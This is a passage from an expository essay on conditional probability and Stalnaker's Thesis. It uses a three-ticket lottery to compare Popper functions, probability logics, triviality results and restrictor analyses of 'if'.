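4. P(X and Y|Z) = P(Y and X|Z). The order of the conjuncts makes no difference either.
5. P(X|Z) + P(not X|Z) = 1, unless P(Y|Z) = 1 for every Y. A proposition and its negation share a probability of 1, except on conditions that make everything certain, as a contradiction does.
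6. P(X and Y|Z) = P(X|Y and Z) × P(Y|Z). To find how probable it is that X and Y are both true, multiply the probability of Y by the probability of X once Y is given too.

Axiom 6 contains the ratio formula. Let Z be a tautology. Conditioning on Z then adds nothing, and the axiom becomes

P(X and Y) = P(X|Y) × P(Y).

If P(Y) is above 0, dividing both sides of the equation by P(Y) gives the ratio formula. In the lottery, 1/3 = P(B|A) × 2/3, so P(B|A) is 1/2, as before. If P(Y) is 0, the equation becomes 0 = P(X|Y) × 0, which is true for any value of P(X|Y), so the unconditional probabilities don't determine the conditional one.

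This allows differences that the ratio cannot represent. Suppose Anna and Ben both learn that ticket 3 won. They now give "ticket 3 won" a probability of 1 and the other two tickets 0, so their unconditional probabilities are identical. But given that ticket 1 or 2 won, Anna can still give ticket 1 a probability of 1/2, while Ben gives it 2/3. One can build such functions in layers. Anna's top layer puts all the probability on ticket 3, and the layer below divides it equally between tickets 1 and 2. For any condition, one applies the ratio formula in the highest layer that gives the condition positive probability.

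*Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016) notes that Popper functions can be defined on every sample space, finite or infinite, but do not have to be countably additive. Their axioms leave many conditional probabilities open. They guarantee that any possible proposition has probability 1 given itself, but they don't make the dart's conditional probability 1/2. That requires the further assumption that the two points are treated alike.

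### The thesis without its proviso

In 1970 Stalnaker did not restrict his thesis to cases where P(A) is above 0. He used a version of Popper's axioms because he wanted to include beliefs in conditionals whose antecedents we know to be false, such as the belief that Kennedy would probably have won in 1964 if nobody had assassinated him. The restriction became necessary for authors who used the ratio formula.

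The proviso excludes some indicative conditionals that people have no use for, such as "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won" when they know that ticket 3 won. But it also excludes "if the dart landed on 1/4 or 3/4, it landed on 1/4", even though nobody has ruled out the antecedent and someone could wonder how probable the conditional is.

Without the proviso, the thesis is harder to satisfy. Once Anna knows that ticket 3 won, her eight propositions all have probability 0 or 1. With the ratio formula, the equation then holds trivially, because conditional probabilities are also 0 or 1 whenever they exist. But if she still gives ticket 1 a probability of 1/2 given that ticket 1 or 2 won, none of the eight propositions has that probability. A matching proposition does exist if we distinguish the six orderings of the tickets. When ticket 3 has won, the orderings 3, 1, 2 and 3, 2, 1 remain, and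 "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won" is true only in the first. Its probability is 1/2 for Anna and 2/3 for Ben, which are the conditional probabilities that their beliefs about the winner no longer determine.

Huw Price, whose 1986 argument Hájek adopts, observed that people often accept a conditional when they have no opinion about its antecedent. "If it is raining in Moscow, the ground in Moscow is wet" is highly assertable even for someone who has no degree of belief about the weather there. If assertability equals conditional probability, as Adams' Thesis says, then conditional probability cannot be the ratio. Hájek rejects the thesis elsewhere, but he keeps this as an argument against the ratio formula for anyone who accepts the thesis. Berto and Özgün likewise use Popper functions for the probabilistic part of their account of acceptability.

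None of this helps against the triviality results. They use antecedents with sharp, positive probabilities, and there every Popper function agrees with the ratio. In *More triviality*, Bradley (1999) studied axioms for conditional probability in the tradition of Popper and David Miller, together with a natural generalization of Stalnaker's Thesis, which he called Adams' thesis. He found that even very weak axioms have only a very restricted range of models in which the generalized thesis holds. Bradley took this to cast severe doubt on any attempt to save the thesis with a non-Boolean semantics, in which conditionals do not combine with "and", "or" and "not" the way sets of worlds do.

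A short calculation shows how little one needs for a conflict. It uses the strengthened condition that Stalnaker rejected, P(A → B|C) = P(B|A and C). If C is B, the right-hand side is P(B|A and B), which is 1. By axiom 6,

P((A → B) and B) = P(A → B|B) × P(B) = P(B).

A conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts, so P(A → B) is at least P(B), and by the thesis so is P(B|A). But if A is "ticket 1 or 2 won" and B is "ticket 1 or 3 won", then P(B) is 2/3 and P(B|A) is only 1/2. Unlike Lewis's proof, this argument doesn't divide the conditional into a part where B is true and a part where B is false, so it doesn't assume that conditionals obey the law of total probability. A defender of the thesis can still avoid this conclusion by rejecting the strengthened condition, and with it either closure or the fixed meaning of "if".

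The calculation also assumes monotonicity, the principle that a proposition is never more probable than anything it entails. In *Adams Conditionals and Non-Monotonic Probabilities*, Bradley (2006) noted that the thesis is incompatible with any monotonic conditional probability that obeys the multiplication rule, and explored systems without monotonicity. These systems yield interesting logics of conditionals, but adding ordinary negation to them forces every probability to be 0 or 1.

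## Both quantities in a logic with probability operators

Stalnaker, Lewis and Hájek all use P to state the probabilities of sentences, but P does not occur in those sentences, which are about things like tickets or assassinations. Logicians have designed formal languages with a probability operator, in which "P(A) is at least 1/2" is a sentence. In such a language, Stalnaker's Thesis is a formula that is true in some models and false in others, and one can check which rule each step of a triviality proof uses.

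### Validity defined by probabilities

Adams kept P out of the language and used it to redefine validity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) presents his definition in terms of uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability. An argument is valid if, for every probability function, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. In the lottery, "ticket 1 lost" and "ticket 2 lost" each have an uncertainty of 1/3. Given that one of the three tickets won, they entail "ticket 3 won", whose uncertainty is 2/3, the maximum the definition allows.

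For sentences built from "and", "or" and "not", exactly the same arguments are valid under this definition as in classical logic. Sernadas, Rasga and Sernadas (2017) proved a similar result for their own notion of probabilistic entailment in *On probability and logic*, and concluded that adding probabilities achieves almost nothing if the language stays the same.

*Probability Logic* (Pfeifer 2019) uses a non-material conditional whose probability is P(B|A). When "if A, B" is inferred from B, the conclusion can then have any probability from 0 to 1, whatever the probability of B. Modus ponens does limit the probability of its conclusion. If P(A) = x and P(B|A) = y, then P(B) lies between xy and xy + 1 − x. In the lottery, these bounds are 1/3 and 2/3, and the actual value is 1/3. Pfeifer doesn't allow these conditionals to be nested, because of Lewis's triviality results.

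The probability bounds for modus ponens are a theorem about Pfeifer's system, but a language with no symbol for probability cannot express them.

### Probability as part of the language

Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern and Nimrod Megiddo published a logic in 1990 that does have such a symbol. *Logic for reasoning about probabilities*, the abstract of an earlier conference version, gives as one example the statement that one event is at least twice as probable as another. Pacuit and Sack (2009), in *Reasoning with Probabilities*, set out the grammar, which has three levels:

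- Factual sentences consist of sentence letters combined with "not" and "and".
- A term is a sum a₁P(X₁) + … + aₙP(Xₙ), where the Xs are factual sentences and the coefficients are fractions or whole numbers, possibly negative.
- A probability formula says that some term is at least r, for a fraction or whole number r, or combines such formulas with "not" and "and".

Other probability formulas are abbreviations. For example, "P(X) ≤ r" is short for "−P(X) ≥ −r", and "P(X) = r" is short for the conjunction of "P(X) ≥ r" and "P(X) ≤ r".

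A model consists of a set of worlds, a probability function μ on sets of worlds, and a list of the worlds in which each sentence letter is true. If μ(X) is the total weight of the worlds where X is true, the truth clause is:

a₁P(X₁) + … + aₙP(Xₙ) ≥ r is true if and only if a₁μ(X₁) + … + aₙμ(Xₙ) ≥ r.

P is a symbol of the language, and μ is the function that interprets it. In the three-ticket model, "P(A) − 2P(B) ≥ 0" is true because 2/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 0.

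The axioms are mostly familiar:

- all tautologies, with modus ponens as a rule of inference;
- P(X) ≥ 0;
- P(X) = 1 if X is a tautology;
- P(X and Y) + P(X and not Y) = P(X);
- P(X) = P(Y) if X and Y are logically equivalent;
- rules for inequalities, which allow one to reorder the terms of a sum, add two inequalities together, or multiply one by a positive number.

The fourth axiom is the law of total probability, with which Lewis's first proof begins.

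Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo proved that this system is complete, meaning that every formula true in all models has a proof. Their proof reduces the problem to linear algebra. With n sentence letters there are 2ⁿ combinations of truth values, and the fourth axiom lets us rewrite every inequality in terms of the probabilities of these combinations. A formula can be true if and only if the resulting system of linear inequalities has a solution, and the axioms are strong enough to reproduce the steps of an algorithm that looks for one.

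For example, suppose that P(X) and P(Y) are both at least 2/3 and P(X and Y) is less than 1/3. The sum P(X) + P(Y) counts a case twice if X and Y are both true and at most once otherwise, so it is at most 1 + P(X and Y). The sum is also at least 4/3, so P(X and Y) must be at least 1/3. The system of inequalities therefore has no solution, and the three claims can be proved inconsistent from the axioms. Halpern and Pucella (2014), in *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities*, find it somewhat surprising that deciding whether a formula can be true is no harder here than in ordinary propositional logic, since both problems are NP-complete.

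The completeness result doesn't extend to infinite sets of premises. "P(X) > 0" is inconsistent with the infinite list "P(X) ≤ 1/2", "P(X) ≤ 1/3", "P(X) ≤ 1/4" and so on, but consistent with any finite part of the list. An ordinary proof uses only finitely many premises, so it cannot derive the contradiction.

### Conditional probability without a conditional

In this language, "P(B|A) = q" can abbreviate

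P(A and B) − qP(A) = 0, and P(A) > 0.

In the lottery, with q = 1/2, the first part is 1/3 − 1/2 × 2/3 = 0. The formula contains neither a conditional nor a proposition with a probability of 1/2, so it is true in the three-world model. The second part is needed because the first would hold for every q if P(A) were 0.

One can even express some conditional probabilities without numbers. Krister Segerberg and Peter Gärdenfors studied languages with a connective for "is at least as probable as". To say that P(B|A) is at least 1/2, one can say that "A and B" is at least as probable as "A and not B". In a later version, one can compare the sums of two lists of probabilities. To say that P(B|A) is at least 2/3, one lists "A and B" three times and A twice, and says that the first list's sum is at least as great as the second's.

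By contrast, a language that has numbers but no sums is too weak. If its only basic formulas have the form "P(X) ≥ q", then no single formula can express that one sentence is at least as probable as another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For the same reason, no single formula can express that P(A and B) is half of P(A).

### Comparing two conditional probabilities

The linear language reaches its limit when the value of the conditional probability is unknown. Suppose we want to say that B is at least as probable given A as D is given C. If P(A) and P(C) are positive, we can clear the fractions:

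P(A and B) × P(C) ≥ P(C and D) × P(A).

This formula multiplies one unknown probability by another, whereas a linear formula multiplies unknown probabilities only by fixed numbers. Linear formulas can only define regions with flat boundaries, and the region this formula defines has a curved boundary. The claim that A and B are independent, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), also multiplies two unknown probabilities, so a linear formula can't express it either.

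One solution is to allow products of probabilities, which makes reasoning harder. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) proves that even simple independence statements make the problem at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers. Some authors had hoped that a language with statements of conditional independence would be a compromise between sums and arbitrary products that added little computational difficulty.

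Another solution is to make conditional probability a basic expression. In *A Logic with Conditional Probability Operators*, Doder, Marinković and colleagues (2010) write CP(B, A) for the probability of B given A, and allow sums and comparisons of such terms. The claim above is then written CP(B, A) ≥ CP(D, C). Their axioms tie CP to the ratio by bounding it above and below with fractions. For instance, if P(A and B) is at least r and P(A) is at most s, then CP(B, A) is at least r/s. The logic also has an inference rule with infinitely many premises, which lets one infer that a term is at least 0 if one can prove that it is at least −1/n for every n. This rule excludes infinitesimal probabilities and makes the logic complete for infinite sets of premises too.

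Doder and colleagues set CP(B, A) to 0 when P(A) is 0. This simplifies the grammar, because CP(B, A) then always has a value. But it means that a possible proposition with probability 0 has probability 0 given itself, which Hájek would reject. It also means that the probabilities of B and "not B" given such a proposition add up to 0 instead of 1. *Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics* (2025) describes a logic that assigns 1 instead of 0 when the condition has probability 0. Both values are conventions, whereas the values of a Popper function can represent how likely someone thinks B is given a condition with probability 0.

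In the language of Doder and colleagues, "CP(B, A)" names a number, like "the height of the tower", so we can't negate it, join it to a sentence with "and", or ask how probable it is. "CP(B, A) = 1/2" is a sentence that we can negate, but it is about probabilities and is not the conditional "if A, B".

### The thesis as a formula

To state the thesis, we have to add an arrow to the language, so that A → B is a sentence and P(A → B) is a term. The thesis then becomes

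P(A → B) × P(A) = P(A and B).

The formula doesn't need the usual restriction to P(A) > 0, since both sides are 0 when P(A) = 0. It contains a product, but one can replace it with an infinite list of linear formulas. For each fraction q, the list includes the formula "if P(A) > 0, then P(A → B) ≥ q if and only if P(A and B) − qP(A) ≥ 0". The list is equivalent to the thesis because it requires P(A → B) and P(B | A) to be at least as great as exactly the same fractions whenever P(A) > 0, and two such numbers must be equal.

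A model must now also determine where A → B is true. In the most general case, it contains an operation that takes any two sets of worlds to a third. The probability axioms hold whatever this operation is. Flaminio, with Lluis Godo and Giuliano Rosella, studies operations that come from a selection function. For each world and each antecedent A, this function picks out a set of worlds, and A → B is true at the original world if B is true in all of them. Their P, however, is a function on propositions rather than an operator in the language.

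They show that if one keeps A fixed and varies B, the probabilities of "if A, B" form a belief function. Belief functions are like probability functions, except that a disjunction of incompatible propositions can have a higher value than the sum of its disjuncts' values. Suppose that in the world where ticket 3 won, the function selects both of the other worlds. Then "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won" is true only in the world where ticket 1 won, and "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 2 won" is true only in the world where ticket 2 won. Each has a probability of 1/3, so their probabilities add up to 2/3, but "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 or 2 won" has a probability of 1.

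Conditional probabilities with the same condition are additive, so the thesis rules out this selection function without our having to compare the numbers. More generally, in a model with finitely many worlds, all with positive probability, the thesis can hold only if the function selects exactly one world for each possible antecedent, as it does on Stalnaker's account. Otherwise there are worlds with positive probability where neither "if A, B" nor "if A, not B" is true, or where both are.

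### One model, some model, every model

The thesis can fail on one set of worlds and still hold in another model. Hájek's counting argument shows that no operation on the three worlds of the lottery makes it true. In the lottery, it is certain that exactly one ticket won, and each ticket has a 1/3 probability of having won. The formulas that express these conditions are also true in the model with six orderings of the tickets, where the thesis holds for all simple conditionals. Every formula without an arrow has the same truth value in both models, so describing the lottery with such formulas does not determine whether there are three worlds or six.

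We can derive a contradiction from Hájek's argument only if we add a premise about the arrow, namely that for one of the eight propositions X about the winner, it is certain that A → B is true if and only if X is. Then P(A → B) is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which contradicts the thesis. In other words, the premise is that the winner determines whether A → B is true. One can accept this premise, but it does not follow from the description of the lottery.

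The thesis is not true in every model either. If the arrow is the material conditional, P(A → B) is 2/3 in the lottery and the formula is false. A defender has to treat the thesis as an additional axiom that restricts how the arrow can be interpreted, rather than as a law of probability.

This axiom can force a model to be infinite. In the logic of 1990, a formula with n sentence letters that is true in some model is also true in a model with at most 2ⁿ worlds. Suppose we add the thesis for all sentences A and B, including those that contain arrows. Any finite number of these formulas can be true together with the description of the lottery in a finite model. But all of them cannot be true together with that description in a finite model, because such a model has only finitely many propositions and Hájek's count applies to them. That requires an infinite model, such as the one whose existence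 van Fraassen proved.

### Probabilities of probabilities

In the language of 1990, P applies only to factual sentences. Modal probability logic removes this restriction by giving each world w its own probability function, P_w. The truth clause changes accordingly:

The formula P(X) ≥ q is true in world w if and only if P_w assigns a probability of at least q to the set of worlds where X is true.

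In this logic, a statement about probabilities can be true in some worlds and false in others, so it can have a probability itself. If the logic represents several people, each has a separate probability operator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two players who are each certain of their own strategy but not of the other's, and so assign probabilities to each other's degrees of belief.

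Suppose that Anna is certain of her own degrees of belief about the lottery. She then has the same probability function in all three worlds. The formula "P(B|A) = 1/2" is true in each of them, so

P(P(B|A) = 1/2) = 1.

This is different from P(A → B) = 1/2, which is false in the three-world model on every interpretation of the arrow. It remains false even if we read "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won" as a statement about Anna's conditional probability, for example that it is high or that it is 1/2. Such statements are propositions, and the probability calculus can handle them without trouble. But Anna is certain either that they are true or that they are false, so their probability is 0 or 1.

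The two claims also come apart when Anna is uncertain about the lottery itself. Suppose she gives a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that it is fair and 1/2 to Ben's suspicion that ticket 1 had twice the chance of either of the others. Let Ch stand for the chances, which differ between worlds. Ch(B|A) is 1/2 if the lottery is fair and 2/3 if Ben is right, so its average is 7/12, or about 0.583. Anna's own conditional probability is

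P(A and B) / P(A) = (5/12) / (17/24) = 10/17,

or about 0.588. It is slightly higher because ticket 3 is more likely to lose if Ben is right, which means that supposing A raises the probability of Ben's hypothesis to 9/17. The same effect, on a larger scale, separates 0.3 from 0.6 in Kaufmann's example of the two bags.

This small difference causes a problem for the thesis. The following argument was worked out for this example and is not taken from the literature. Suppose the thesis holds for the chances in every world, as it does if we use the six orderings. Then Ch(A → B) is 1/2 if the lottery is fair and 2/3 if Ben is right. By Miller's principle, the probability of X, given that the chance of X is b, should be b. If this principle applies to conditionals, Anna's probability for A → B must be the average of the two chances, 7/12. But if the thesis also holds for Anna's probabilities,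 her probability for A → B must be 10/17.

Nobody learns anything in this argument, so giving up closure under conditionalization doesn't solve the problem. One has to deny that the thesis holds for both chances and degrees of belief, restrict Miller's principle to sentences without arrows, or let the arrow mean different things inside Ch and inside P. The last option has some appeal, since the two operators are relative to different background information, but then the chance of the conditional is no guide to how probable Anna should think it is.

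To state the thesis for every world, we need a modal language with products of probabilities. *Coalgebraic Reasoning with Global Assumptions in Arithmetic Modal Logics* (2020) provides one in which each state has its own probabilities. Earlier logics with products were purely propositional or used a single distribution over all worlds. If the thesis is true in every world of such a model, one conditional satisfies it for all the model's probability functions. The tailoring versions of the thesis that Hájek and Hall distinguish would need a separate operation for each world.

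### Learning as an operator

The last addition to the language is an operator for learning. The formula [A]X means that X is true after everyone conditionalizes on A. To evaluate it in a world, we replace every probability function in the model with the result of conditionalizing it on A, then check whether X is true in the same world of the new model. The worlds and the facts about who won stay the same.

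The operator obeys a reduction law, which allows us to calculate new probabilities from old ones. In any world where A is true,

[A](P(X) ≥ q) if and only if P([A]X|A) ≥ q,

provided P(A) is above 0. The new probability of X is the old probability, given A, that X *would be true after learning A*. If X is about tickets only, learning A makes no difference to whether it is true. [A]X is then equivalent to X, and the law reduces to the ordinary rule that the new probability of X is the old P(X|A).

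If X mentions probabilities, the ordinary rule can fail. Let X be "ticket 1 has a probability of 1/3", and suppose Anna learns A, that ticket 1 or 2 won. Before the announcement, X is true in every world, so its probability given A is 1. After the announcement, ticket 1 has a probability of 1/2, so X is false in every world and has a probability of 0. The law gives the correct answer because [A]X was already false in every world before the announcement. Anna conditionalized correctly, and X changed its truth value because her probabilities changed.

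### A step in Lewis's proof

The encyclopedia doesn't apply the reduction law to Lewis's proof, and the derivation below is not from a published source. Let A and B be the usual sentences about the lottery, and suppose that the thesis holds both before and after Anna learns whether ticket 1 won.

1. [B](P(A → B) = 1). After Anna learns B, P(A and B) equals P(A), so the thesis gives the conditional a probability of 1.
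2. P([B](A → B)|B) = 1. This follows from line 1 by the reduction law.
3. P(A → B|B) = 1. This replaces [B](A → B) with A → B.

The same three steps, applied to "not B", give P(A → B|not B) = 0. By the law of total probability, P(A → B) then equals P(B), which is 1/3. This contradicts the thesis.

Lines 1 and 2 use only the thesis and the law for conditionalizing. Line 3 also needs a principle one might call persistence: where C is true, A → B is true before everyone learns C if and only if it is true afterwards. This is the formal counterpart of Lewis's assumption that the conditional has a fixed interpretation. Persistence holds for sentences about tickets but fails for sentences about probabilities, so whether it holds for A → B depends on which kind of sentence a conditional resembles.

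In a model where persistence fails, the thesis can survive both announcements. Boylan and Mandelkern's version of the six orderings, in which the conditional depends on what Anna's evidence leaves open, is such a model. There the step from line 2 to line 3 fails for "not B":

P([not B](A → B)|not B) = 0, but P(A → B|not B) = 1/4.

The thesis requires only the first value to be 0. Lewis's proof needs the second to be 0 as well.

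Hájek's argument about bold and moderate rules also relies on persistence, although it allows other ways of learning. Moderation guarantees that the old proposition keeps some probability, but Anna may no longer be able to express it with the same words.

Goldstein and Santorio avoid line 3 by a different route, because their rule for learning, which crosses tickets out of the orderings, does not obey the reduction law. All six orderings survive in a shortened form, so the new probability of X is the old probability that X is true in the shortened ordering, with no condition attached:

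[A](P(X) ≥ q) if and only if P([A]X) ≥ q.

The drawback is that even a sentence about tickets can change its truth value. For example, "Ticket 2 won" is false in the ordering 1, 2, 3 but true in the ordering 2, 3, which remains when 1 is removed.

### What the logic leaves open

We can describe a failure of persistence in two ways. A contextualist says that Anna's sentence expressed one proposition before the announcement and expresses another now. Or we can say that its meaning stayed the same, but that its truth depends on a body of information as well as on the world. The formal clause is the same either way, since it only specifies whether A → B is true in a given world of a given model. To choose between the descriptions, we would have to consider what people believe, assert and disagree about when they use conditionals.

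The probability axioms also give no reason to prefer one set of laws for the conditional to another. Flaminio and his co-authors list these laws with the corresponding conditions on selection functions. "If A, A" is always true if and only if the selected worlds are always A-worlds. "If A, B, or if A, not B" is always true if and only if the selection function never selects more than one world. One can add any of these laws to a logic with probability operators and then ask how much of the thesis remains consistent.

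Recent logics use the arrow in very different ways. *Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic* (2026) can express that a sentence about the results of actions has a probability of at least q, but it defines the arrow using "not" and "or", and it does not allow probability operators inside one another. The thesis would therefore need a new connective there. *Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics* describes a logic with truth degrees that expresses conditional probability as an implication between two statements about probability. In the lottery, P(A) has a truth degree of 2/3 and P(A and B) has a truth degree of 1/3, so the implication from P(A) to P(A and B) has a truth degree of 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 1/2. This is the correct conditional probability, but it is not the probability of a sentence "if A, B".

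*Probabilistic Weak Contraposition* (2026) allows conditionals inside conditionals and reports that Lewis's results do not apply. In its framework, a conditional is a quantity that can take values between 0 and 1 rather than a set of worlds, so the paper assigns it a prevision, or expected value.

Each of these designs allows more than one translation of some ordinary English sentences. "The probability that ticket 1 won if ticket 1 or 2 won is 1/2" could mean P(A → B) = 1/2, with "if" as a connective inside the operator. It could also mean P(B|A) = 1/2. On that reading, "if" only helps specify which of two probabilities the speaker means, and no conditional sentence has a probability. Both formulas are grammatical, but only the second is true in the three-world model.

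## "If" as a restriction on a probability operator

Linguists had reasons for reading "if" as part of a probability operator that were independent of probability and the triviality results. David Lewis described this use of "if" with words such as "usually", "always" and "sometimes" in 1975, a year before he published his triviality proof. The linguist Angelika Kratzer later extended his idea to "must", "might" and "probably", and argued that every if-clause works this way.

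### Usually, if

Khoo (2011), in *Operators or restrictors?*, gives a typical example: "If John didn't work at home, he usually worked in his office." Suppose John spent 80 of 100 working days at home, 5 in his office and 15 in a café. The sentence is false, because he was in the café on 15 of the 20 days he didn't work at home. But the material conditional "he worked at home or in his office" is usually true, since it holds on 85 of the 100 days. If he instead spent 15 days in his office and 5 in the café, the sentence is true, but the conjunction "he didn't work at home and he worked in his office" is usually false, since it holds on only 15 days.

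No other truth-functional connective does better. It would have to make the conditional true on office days, false on café days, and either true on all the home days or false on all of them. Because there are 80 home days, they alone would determine whether the sentence is true, although it isn't about them.

Lewis's solution was that the if-clause restricts the days "usually" ranges over, rather than joining two sentences into a third. The question is then whether John was in his office on most of the days when he was not at home. "Usually" therefore has two places, like "most" in "most days away from home are office days", and the if-clause fills the first.

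### The same analysis for probability

The sentence "The probability that ticket 1 won if ticket 1 or 2 won is 1/2" also contains an operator that an if-clause could restrict. Vandenburgh contrasts two logical forms for such sentences. In P(A → B) = 1/2, the operator applies to a conditional proposition, whereas in P(B|A) = 1/2 it takes two arguments, and the if-clause supplies one of them.

| | P(A → B) | P(B\|A) |
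|---|---|---|
| What the operator measures | A → B | B |
| Worlds it ranges over | all three | those where ticket 1 or 2 won |
| Weight of each world | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Possible results in the lottery | 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 | 1/2 |

With the second form, we never need to know whether a conditional is true in the world where ticket 3 won.

If this analysis is right, Stalnaker's Thesis loses most of its interest. Schwarz points out in *The probability that if A then B* that the English statement of the thesis would then express only the identity P(B|A) = P(B|A). On this analysis, the thesis sounds true because it is trivially true, and Schwarz is puzzled that people work so hard to find a semantics that makes it true in some other way.

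The analysis also fits Girotto and Johnson-Laird's card experiment, in which people asked for the probability of a conditional took the question to be about a conditional probability. On the restrictor view, they understood the question correctly.

### Why no connective can replace the restriction

Égré and Cozic (2011) argue in *If-Clauses and Probability Operators* that Lewis's triviality result belongs with a familiar kind of theorem about words like "most". Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper used such theorems in 1981 to show that "most As are Bs" does not reduce to a statement of the form "most things are such and such".

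The word "half" illustrates the reason. Suppose there are three blocks, two of them red, and exactly one of the red blocks is square. Then half the red blocks are square. We can't express this by saying that half the blocks satisfy some description built from "red" and "square", because any such description applies to zero, one, two or three blocks, and none of these numbers is half of three.

The lottery has the same structure, with worlds in place of blocks. *Triviality and the logic of restricted quantification* (Charlow 2022) presents Égré and Cozic's theorem, which starts from a language with a two-place operator for "the probability of B given A is exactly α". They ask whether adding a connective → could make this always equivalent to "the probability of A → B is exactly α". In the three-ticket model, the first statement is true when α is 1/2, but the second cannot be, because no set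 of worlds has a total weight of 1/2. Hájek's count thus becomes a proof that the two-place operator can express something that a one-place operator and a connective cannot.

The theorem concerns a single probability of a single compound sentence, so a language that allows sums can still express P(B|A) = 1/2 by comparing P(A and B) with P(A). The theorem also requires the connective to work in every model, so it doesn't rule out van Fraassen's approach, in which the space of possibilities is rich enough to contain a partner for each conditional probability. But it does mean that his approach has to justify the extra possibilities. If "half the red blocks are square" doesn't give us a reason to believe in extra blocks, the answer 1/2 in the lottery doesn't by itself give us a reason to believe in extra possibilities.

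### What happens to Lewis's proof

Lewis split the conditional into a part where B is true and a part where B is false, and weighted the two parts by P(B) and P(not B). Vandenburgh accepts Lewis's values for the two parts, 1 and 0, but rejects the weights. Once the antecedent has restricted the operator to the A-worlds, the law of total probability applies within those worlds. For any C that leaves both parts possible, it gives

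P(B|A) = P(B|A and C) × P(C|A) + P(B|A and not C) × P(not C|A).

If C is B, the right-hand side becomes 1 × P(B|A) + 0 × P(not B|A), which is P(B|A). In the lottery the weights are 1/2 and 1/2, and the answer is 1/2. Lewis used weights of 1/3 and 2/3, which include the world where ticket 3 won, although the antecedent excludes it. The same mistake gives 0.3 instead of 0.6 in Kaufmann's two-bag example.

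Bradley's argument fails for a similar reason. He needed a case where A → B is true and B is false, so that someone could give the conditional positive probability and its consequent probability 0. But if the probability of "if A, B" is the share of the A-worlds where B is true, only worlds where both A and B are true contribute to it. So if B has probability 0 and A does not, the conditional also has probability 0, as Bradley's Preservation condition requires.

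The view does better than van Fraassen's infinite sequences on "if ticket 1 or 2 won, then if ticket 1 did not win, ticket 2 did", an apparently certain sentence to which the sequences assign a probability of 3/4. The first if-clause removes the worlds where ticket 3 won, the second removes those where ticket 1 won, and the probability that ticket 2 won is 1 in the remaining worlds. Since two successive if-clauses remove the same worlds as one if-clause with "and", Vandenburgh also gets the Import-Export principle for probabilities without the trivial consequences it has for conditional propositions.

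### Conditionals without a visible operator

So far every sentence has contained a word for the if-clause to restrict. But suppose Ben says "if ticket 1 or 2 won, ticket 1 won", which has no such word. Kratzer proposes that sentences like this contain an unpronounced "must". Ben's sentence then means that, among the worlds the evidence leaves open, ticket 1 won in every world where ticket 1 or 2 won.

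Some evidence supports this. In *Restriction without Quantification*, Ciardelli (2021) notes that "if Alice left, she went to London" seems to convey the same information as "if Alice left, she must have gone to London". Both also clash with "it might be that she left and went to Paris".

However, the silent "must" gives the wrong probabilities. Ticket 2 may have won, so on this reading Ben's sentence is certainly false and should have probability 0. Willer (2024), in *Credences for strict conditionals*, describes the same problem for "if the die came up even, it came up two". People give this a probability of 1/3, although they know that four and six are also even.

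Defenders of Kratzer can reply that nobody really assigns 1/3 to the bare sentence. Someone who seems to do so is judging that if the die came up even, there is a one in three chance that it came up two. This sentence has an explicit operator, so it doesn't need a silent one. Willer instead keeps the idea that conditionals are about all the antecedent worlds and changes the account of confidence. He distinguishes failing to accept a conditional from rejecting it. Anna does not accept Ben's sentence, but she would reject it only if she rejected "ticket 1 won" on the supposition that ticket 1 or 2 won. Her confidence then measures how likely further information is to lead her to accept the sentence.

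The reply on Kratzer's behalf works less well when the if-clause and the probability word occur in different sentences. In an example of Charlow's, an urn contains ten marbles. Nine are big, and eight of the big ones are red. Somebody predicts, "If you draw a big marble, it will be red." Charlow thinks a listener can correctly say that the likelihood of what this person said is 8/9. The listener's sentence contains no if-clause, so 8/9 seems to be the probability of whatever the speaker asserted.

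Kratzer suggests that the listener's phrase refers only to the consequent, "it will be red", while the restriction to big marbles carries over from the earlier sentence. This is hard to believe, because the speaker did not say that the marble would be red. Charlow mentions the possibility that the phrase refers to the two clauses as a pair, with one restricting the operator and the other supplying the proposition whose probability it measures, but he doubts that anyone can develop this satisfactorily. He also feels some pull towards calling the prediction simply false, as the silent "must" would imply. The experimental evidence is also mixed, since fewer than half of the people who judged how probable it was that Vittorio's assertion was true gave the conditional probability.

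### Triviality for the silent "must"

If Ben's sentence contains a silent "must", it expresses a proposition, and a proposition ought to have a probability. Charlow (2015), in *Triviality For Restrictor Conditionals*, derives Lewis's conclusion for this proposition without assuming Stalnaker's Thesis. The argument runs as follows:

1. "If A, must B" is about the A-worlds that the evidence leaves open, and the evidence is the same in every open world.
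2. After Anna learns B, every open world is a B-world, so every open A-world is too. As long as A is still possible, "if A, must B" now has a probability of 1.
3. After she learns "not B" instead, no open A-world is a B-world. If A is still possible, "if A, must B" has a probability of 0.
4. The conditional probability of a sentence given C is the probability that it has after one learns C.
5. By steps 2 to 4, the conditional has a probability of 1 given B and 0 given "not B". By the law of total probability, its probability is P(B).

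Charlow identifies step 4 as the weak point, using a three-ticket lottery. In the lottery this result is 1/3, but the conditional is false in all three worlds before Anna learns anything, so its probability should be 0. Before she learns which ticket won, "ticket 1 must have won" is also false in every world, so its probability is 0, as is its conditional probability given that ticket 1 won. Once she learns that ticket 1 won, its probability is 1. The sentence's truth value changes with her evidence, as does that of "ticket 1 has a probability of 1/3". Persistence therefore fails for the sentence, and so step 4 fails.

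Charlow tries to preserve the step by taking conditional probability as basic and requiring it to match what one would believe on supposing the condition. The drawback is that the order of the conjuncts then matters. "Ticket 1 won and it must have won" has probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, while "ticket 1 must have won and it did win" has probability 0. Popper's axioms rule this out, but Charlow finds it acceptable because order already matters in ordinary talk with "might" and "must".

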